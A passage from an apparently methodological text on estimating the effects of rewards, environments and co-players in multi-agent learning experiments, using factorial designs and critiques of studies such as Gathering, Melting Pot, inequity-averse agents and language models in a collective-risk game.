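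A variance share can describe a particular set of runs, as long as it is reported with the mix of environments and rewards. It doesn't support the same percentage for another set. None of these measures can support an unrestricted claim that environments matter more than objectives, because environments matter more in some cases of the pond game and objectives matter more in others.

A defensible claim about Gathering would be much narrower. An example would be that cutting the regrowth delay by a stated amount lowers the firing rate more than switching from selfish to joint rewards does, for agents trained from scratch by the same learning rule on maps within a stated range of apple supplies.

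## Estimating the effects in training experiments

The pond game is small enough to solve by hand, but testing a claim about Gathering requires training runs. An experimenter can estimate most of the effects defined so far with a factorial design, which involves training agents under every combination of the chosen settings.

### A design with 120 runs

For the pond game, the design has two reward functions for A (selfish and team), two environments (E1 and E2) and three conditions for B. B either learns alongside A, has a frozen policy of always grabbing, or has a frozen policy of always restraining itself. That makes 12 combinations, and ten random seeds for each make 120 training runs. A learns from scratch in all of them. If learning leads to best responses, the expected number of grabbers is:

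| B's condition | E1, A selfish | E1, A on team reward | E2, A selfish | E2, A on team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Always grabs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always restrains itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each effect is a difference between cells in the same row.

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Total effect of A's reward | First row, team minus selfish, in one pond |
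| Total effect of the environment | First row, E2 minus E1, under one reward |
| Controlled direct effect of either | The same subtraction in the second or third row |
| Interaction | The reward's effect in E2 minus its effect in E1 |

The rows should stay separate. If two selfish learners both grab in E2, averaging the reward's effect over all 120 runs gives −1, but that figure mixes total and controlled effects and has no clear meaning.

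Estimating natural effects requires extra training runs. Suppose two selfish learners in E2 both restrain themselves in six of ten seeds and both grab in the other four, so the average number of grabbers is 0.8. The total effect of the team reward is then −0.8. To estimate the natural direct effect, the experimenter freezes B's policy from each seed and trains A against it on the team reward. The number of grabbers stays at zero in the six restrained seeds and falls from two to one in the other four, so the effect is −0.4. If B were instead a script that always grabs, the effect would be −1.

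Post-policy effects need no further training, because the experimenter only has to test the finished agents in the other environment.

### Reporting the spread across seeds

With six runs at 0 grabbers and four at 2, the usual 95% interval around the average of 0.8 is about 0.06 to 1.54. This is too wide to tell whether the team reward has a larger effect in E2 than in E1, where it removes one grabber. The average is also misleading, since no run had close to 0.8 grabbers. It is better to report the result of every seed, or at least how many runs reached each outcome.

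Ten seeds can also miss an outcome altogether. If training reaches a particular equilibrium in one run out of ten, ten seeds will miss it 35% of the time and five seeds 59% of the time.

The number of training runs determines how much one learns about training, however many test episodes each run provides. A thousand episodes played by one trained pair precisely estimate that pair's behaviour, but another seed might have produced a different pair. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, where language models play in groups of six. Because the players in one game react to the same history, the researchers count each game as one observation and calculate intervals by repeatedly resampling whole games.

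### Frozen co-players in unfamiliar situations

Freezing B is easy in the pond game because neither agent observes anything, but in Gathering, B's policy takes an image as input. Suppose B learned beside a peaceful partner on a rich map, and the experimenter then freezes B and trains a new A against it on a barren map. B will now see empty ground and a rival aiming at it, perhaps for the first time.

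Training barely constrains how B's network responds to such images. Similarly, when no worker went to university in the job market game, any rule for hiring graduates was a best response for the firm. Two copies of B trained from different seeds may behave identically in training but differently when attacked, with one fleeing and the other standing still. If B stands still, A may learn to shoot it, and the experimenter could mistake an accident of B's training for an effect of A's reward.

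Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) faced this problem when they built Melting Pot, a test suite that places trained agents among fixed co-players, called bots (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). They trained the bots alongside others likely to resemble the agents the bots would later meet. For a game based on rock, paper, scissors, they trained specialists in each of the three choices together with agents that were free to choose. They then watched each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with familiar and unfamiliar partners, and rejected those that did not behave as intended.

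This solution works for controlled effects, because the experimenter is free to choose a robust policy for B. It doesn't work for the natural direct effect, which requires the policy B actually learned, even if that policy performs badly with the new A. The experimenter can still freeze the policies B learned from several training seeds and check whether the result depends on which one is paired with A.

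### What published experiments changed

Published experiments usually cover only part of such a design. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) changed reward functions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) varied both the environment and the initial attitudes of language-model agents. The table classifies these experiments and the others in this section.

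| Experiment | Changed | Who could adapt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | Apple regrowth, length of time-outs | Both agents, by training | Total effect of the dynamics |
| Hughes and colleagues | Rewards of one or all of five agents | All five, by training | Total effect of the rewards |
| Leibo and colleagues, Melting Pot | Rewards in training, then co-players | Nobody after training | Post-policy effect of new co-players |
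| Gupta and colleagues | Resource, initial attitudes | Language models, during a simulation | Effects of the dynamics and of starting policies |
| Huynh and colleagues | Risk, stated goal, co-players | Language models, within one game | Effects on models with fixed weights |
| Liu and colleagues | One agent's reward and network | All agents, by training | Total effect of the combined change |

### Scarcity and capture bonuses

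In Gathering, a longer time-out leaves less time when both players are in the game, which could change the number of times they shoot each other even if their policies stay the same. Leibo and colleagues therefore divided the number of shots by that time.

In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward. The wolves hunted together more when the researchers increased either the radius or the bonus for a joint capture. Both settings only determine how many points the wolves get for being in certain positions, so a mechanised diagram would put them in the reward functions. The Gathering and Wolfpack experiments therefore estimate the effects of different nodes, although the paper presents both as effects of the environment.

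Another problem is the outcome Leibo and colleagues measured, the average number of wolves per capture. If this counts the wolves inside the radius, as the reward does, a wider radius would raise the average even if the wolves moved exactly as before.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a reward that depends on how their own score compares with the scores of others. If agent $i$ is one of $N$ agents and scores $r_i$, its reward is

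$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The first sum penalises the agent for having less reward than others, and the second penalises it for having more, which the researchers liken to envy and guilt respectively. Because agents collect rewards at different moments, the researchers applied the formula to running totals in which older rewards count for less. They got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

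In the experiments, groups of five agents trained in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents have picked all its apples. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable because it fined agents that took too much. The fines also used up much of the group's reward.

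The effect of the reward therefore depends on the environment, as it does in the pond game, where envy would make matters worse. In E2, an A with $\alpha = 5$ gets 0 − 5 × 3 = −15 if it restrains itself while B grabs. If B restrains itself with probability $p$, A gains $16 - 17p$ by grabbing, so A grabs unless $p$ is at least 16/17. A selfish A would restrain itself if $p$ were at least 1/2. An envious agent in the pond can avoid falling behind only by grabbing, whereas one in Harvest can fine its rivals.

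Cleanup and Harvest differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show which difference in the dynamics matters. Hughes and colleagues tested one explanation by delaying the extra reward. The benefit disappeared, which suggests that guilt and envy help because they give agents an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise show up much later. An agent that could already connect its actions with delayed consequences might gain less from the same reward.

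The envious agent in Harvest would be a good case to test with frozen co-players. The other four agents presumably took fewer apples because they learned to avoid fines. If so, freezing them at their old policies should remove most of the improvement. When all five agents learn, the experiment measures only the total effect.

Games with the same name can also have different rewards. In Hughes and colleagues' version, cleaning only takes an agent's time, but in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* the agent also loses 1 point. Someone who compared results from the two papers would be comparing different reward functions without noticing.

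### Trained agents among strangers

A Melting Pot test combines a game with a "background population" of bots. The researchers train a population of agents on the game, freeze it, and then mix its members with bots that were not part of their training. The 2021 version has about 85 such tests across 21 games. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this approach and assumes agents have already learned the game, so that poor results reflect the unfamiliar co-players.

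Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods, using individual rewards and, except in purely competitive games, shared rewards as well. Agents with shared rewards did worse on average with strangers than agents with individual rewards. In Stag Hunt, agents trained with shared rewards under two of the methods scored about as well as selfish agents in training but closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so bots that defected could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only agents with shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random play.

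Melting Pot's test scores measure how well a trained policy performs with co-players it did not train with. They are not controlled direct effects of the reward, even though the bots' policies are fixed, because measuring those effects would require letting the agent learn against the fixed bots. Melting Pot's agents learned among themselves and could not adjust afterwards.

The suite does include suitable runs for individual reward. To find out how high a score was possible, the researchers trained "exploiters" with this reward directly against the bots for up to a billion steps. They suggest that exploiters which share rewards with each other might do better in games that need cooperation. Training these as well and comparing the two groups would give the controlled direct effect of sharing rewards.

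Leibo and colleagues trained each method once per game. Averages over many games can still be informative, but a difference between methods in a single game may come from the random seed.

### Language models in a collective-risk game

In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability $p$. If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when $p$ is below 1/2 and by reaching the target exactly when $p$ is above 1/2.

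The researchers tested five commercial models in 3,950 games, with ten games for each combination of settings. They varied the environment through $p$, the objective through the prompt and the co-players through scripts and mixed groups.

Changing the risk had little effect. Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk, and four paid even when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. The models also adapted little to scripted partners. When the other five players always paid 0, the target was out of reach, and when they always paid 4, they reached it without the model's contribution. The best response in both cases was to pay nothing, but no model did so consistently.

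The outcome depended heavily on the co-players. Six players who each pay 2 in every round reach exactly the target of 120. If one pays nothing in the last round, the pool stops at 118 and all six may lose their savings. A group that pays more than its share can still reach 120 when one player misses a payment.

The models' weights stayed fixed and the models learned about the risk only from the prompt, so the experiment shows how existing models respond to a description of the environment. Models trained on this game at different risk levels might respond quite differently, so the results do not rule out that risk shapes the behaviour of learning agents. Huynh and colleagues also chose the kind of model that companies might deploy in large numbers, including two versions without extended reasoning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models tend to free-ride in a public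 goods game, so these findings may not apply to them.

### Whether a prompt can replace a reward function

Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt states no goal for the player and calls the pool a "climate account" that the group must fill. A second version uses neutral wording, and a third adds to this wording that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Comparing the second and third isolates the effect of the stated goal.

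Neutral wording alone made little difference. The stated goal reduced payments at zero risk for most models, which is some of the effect one would expect from a selfish reward function. But such a function should also affect how agents respond to other risk levels, and only GPT-5.6 Luna also paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Several models could identify which choice had the higher expected payoff at a given risk, yet paid about the same amount whatever the risk.

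In a mechanised diagram, a prompt is an ordinary node with an information arrow to the model's decision, so changing it once the model is trained is a post-policy intervention. Changing the reward function acts earlier, by altering which policy the model learns. Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the reward function if training has taught the model to pursue whatever goal is in its prompt, but researchers have to test this for each model and across environments.

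An agent still has an objective when the goal is removed from its prompt. The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* were not told to cooperate, and the paper attributes their cooperation to their own tendencies. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies such tendencies by estimating a model's preferences from its choices in three social dilemmas. The prompt states the co-player's rule, so uncertainty about the co-player should not be mistaken for a preference. Researchers who want to change an actual reward function can train the model on it, as Garcia Segura and colleagues did with small Gemma models.

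Gupta and colleagues use a two-by-two design that varies whether the resource is rich or scarce and whether the agents start out altruistic or selfish. The agents receive no reward function or payoff table, so they have to infer the consequences of harvesting from what happens to them and their peers. They can also punish each other and vote on rules. The altruistic and selfish attitudes are starting strategies that agents can later revise, so this factor is closer to a starting policy than to an objective.

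One of the two outcomes Gupta and colleagues measure, how long the group survives, also depends directly on the resource. If the agents always harvest 40% of the stock, their regrowth formula multiplies a nearly empty stock by $0.6(1+r)$ each round, where $r$ is the growth rate. This factor is 0.84 at $r = 0.4$, so the stock dies out, and 1.08 at $r = 0.8$, so the stock recovers, although the agents behave the same way in both cases. The other measure, efficiency, partly corrects for this by dividing the harvest by the largest sustainable harvest.

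*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses abundance as a negative control, a condition in which the effect should vanish if the proposed explanation is right. If agents appeared to overuse a plentiful resource as badly as a scarce one, the measure of overuse would be suspect.

### Guiding one agent in a team

The study by Liu and colleagues is unusual because it uses a MAID to design a training experiment. They ask whether giving one agent an extra goal can improve the whole team's coordination. All the agents learn, and in the diagram each has a utility for the shared task, $U_{task}$. The guided agent, which has the extra goal, maximises $U_{task} + U_{sec}$, where $U_{sec}$ scores that goal.

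An example in the paper shows why this might work. Two companies share a warehouse, and each company's robots can save space or prioritise speed.

| | B saves space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A prioritises speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both agents save space and one in which both prioritise speed. If A gets a bonus larger than 2 for saving space, A saves space whatever B does and B's best response is to do the same, so only the better equilibrium, in which both save space, remains. With a bonus of 1, A still prefers speed when B chooses speed, so both equilibria remain.

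#### The experiments

The first test was a navigation game in which three agents spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding. The guided agent had the extra goal of approaching a particular landmark or, in another version, the landmark farthest from its teammates. The second test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Here the guided agent's extra goal was to follow a convention that human players use. Under one convention, a player who gives a hint should point out any 5 that a teammate does not yet know about, because there is only one 5 of each colour. The guided agent lost a point whenever it gave a different hint instead.

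The guided agent also had an extra network module, which received its observations and its latest score on the extra goal. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the training, with five seeds each and 95% intervals:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Extra goal without the module, against no guidance | Total effect of the reward change |
| Extra goal with the module, against extra goal alone | Effect of the module |
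| Extra goal and module, against no guidance | Effect of both together |
| All agents guided, against one agent guided | Effect of guiding more agents |

In Hanabi, as in navigation, independent learners with the extra goal and the module did as well as centrally trained teams on the shared task, and sometimes better. The extra goal alone also led the guided agent to follow the convention or reach its landmark, but the team did notably worse on the shared task than with the module. The new reward alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Guiding every agent led to similar task scores but less success with the extra goal.

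The choice of which agent to guide mattered slightly. In a navigation game with one fast agent and two of normal speed, guiding a normal one helped the team more than guiding the fast one. Guidance also worked in four-player Hanabi.

A Hanabi experiment with noisy observations compared agents that could adapt to the noise during training with agents that could not. When noise was present in both training and testing, the guided team still generally outperformed unguided ones. When noise appeared only in testing, at a tenth of that level, the guided team did no better on the shared task than an unguided baseline whose agents share one network. The agents could learn to cope with a lot of noise, but even a little hurt the performance of policies trained without it.

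#### What the study estimates

The teammates also learn in every comparison, so the experiments measure total effects. Liu and colleagues want to know whether one agent can improve coordination by influencing the others, but their results cannot separate that influence from the guided agent's own better play. They could separate the two by freezing the teammates at the policies they learned without guidance and training only the guided agent. If most of the improvement vanished, that part would have come from changes in the teammates' policies.

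The formal definition of the effect averages over equilibria, whereas the experiments report average scores over five training runs, which may not have reached equilibria. The researchers take consistent use of a convention in Hanabi as strong evidence that the agents reached the preferred equilibrium. But a team can follow a convention even if one of its members could do better by changing its policy. Confirming an equilibrium would also require retraining each agent while the others' policies stay fixed, and checking that it gains nothing.

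The proof that good guidance exists shows only that some guidance does not lower the probability of the desired payoff, which is also true of giving no guidance, and that a best form of guidance exists under certain mathematical conditions. It does not show how large the benefit is.

#### Dependence on the diagram

The prediction that guidance makes independent learning easier by removing the cycle between the agents' policies depends on the arrows that Liu and colleagues draw. The guided agent's reward still includes the shared task, whose score depends on what the teammates do. If the diagram shows that dependence and the agents move at the same time, the arrow from the teammates' policies returns under Hammond and colleagues' relevance test, and so does the cycle.

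In the warehouse example, a bonus above 2 makes this arrow harmless and a bonus of 1 does not, although the graph is the same. The good results with independent learners are therefore compatible with the prediction, but they could also come from an extra goal strong enough to make one agent predictable. Varying the weight on $U_{sec}$ while keeping the module the same would help distinguish these explanations.

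The method relies on a correct diagram. If an arrow is missing, a designer could expect easy learning where the policies in fact depend on each other, or could guide an agent that has little influence. The error would affect only the explanation and the choice of agent, and the measured difference between guided and unguided teams would still be correct because the training runs do not need the diagram.

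### Software and computing cost

For small games, software can replace training. Hammond and colleagues published PyCID, an open-source Python library that draws MAIDs and computes their equilibria. It can help with pre-policy questions if one changes a table before solving the game, and with post-policy questions if one changes it afterwards.

PyCID divides a game into parts that it can solve one at a time, starting with decisions that do not depend on the others. If several decisions depend on each other, it converts that part into a game tree and passes it to Gambit, a standard program for solving games. Dividing the game can save a great deal of time, but the tree still grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed variables. The tree for the pond game has four endings. In Gathering, each of the two players has eight actions, so just ten steps of a 1,000-step episode allow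 $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, sequences of actions.

Training avoids the tree but takes computing time. Liu and colleagues needed about five minutes on a single graphics processor for a run of the navigation game and an hour for Hanabi. At those speeds, the 120-run design would take 10 hours for navigation and five days for Hanabi, not counting the time to choose settings. Two more frozen policies for the co-players would add 80 runs.

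One compromise is to reduce a large game to a few trained policies, measure how they score against each other and solve the resulting small game. Leibo and colleagues did this for Gathering, using peaceful and aggressive policies. Huynh and colleagues did it with their five language models to find out which would spread if players copied those who earned more. Within a group, a player who pays less than another never earns less. In a population of six, copying therefore favoured the model that paid least, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, copying favoured a model that paid exactly the fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

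The small game's usefulness depends on which policies are selected for it, because it cannot show what agents would do if they learned something new. The table of scores can also take many runs to complete, since five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations. Huynh and colleagues tested the 55 that contain at most two different models.
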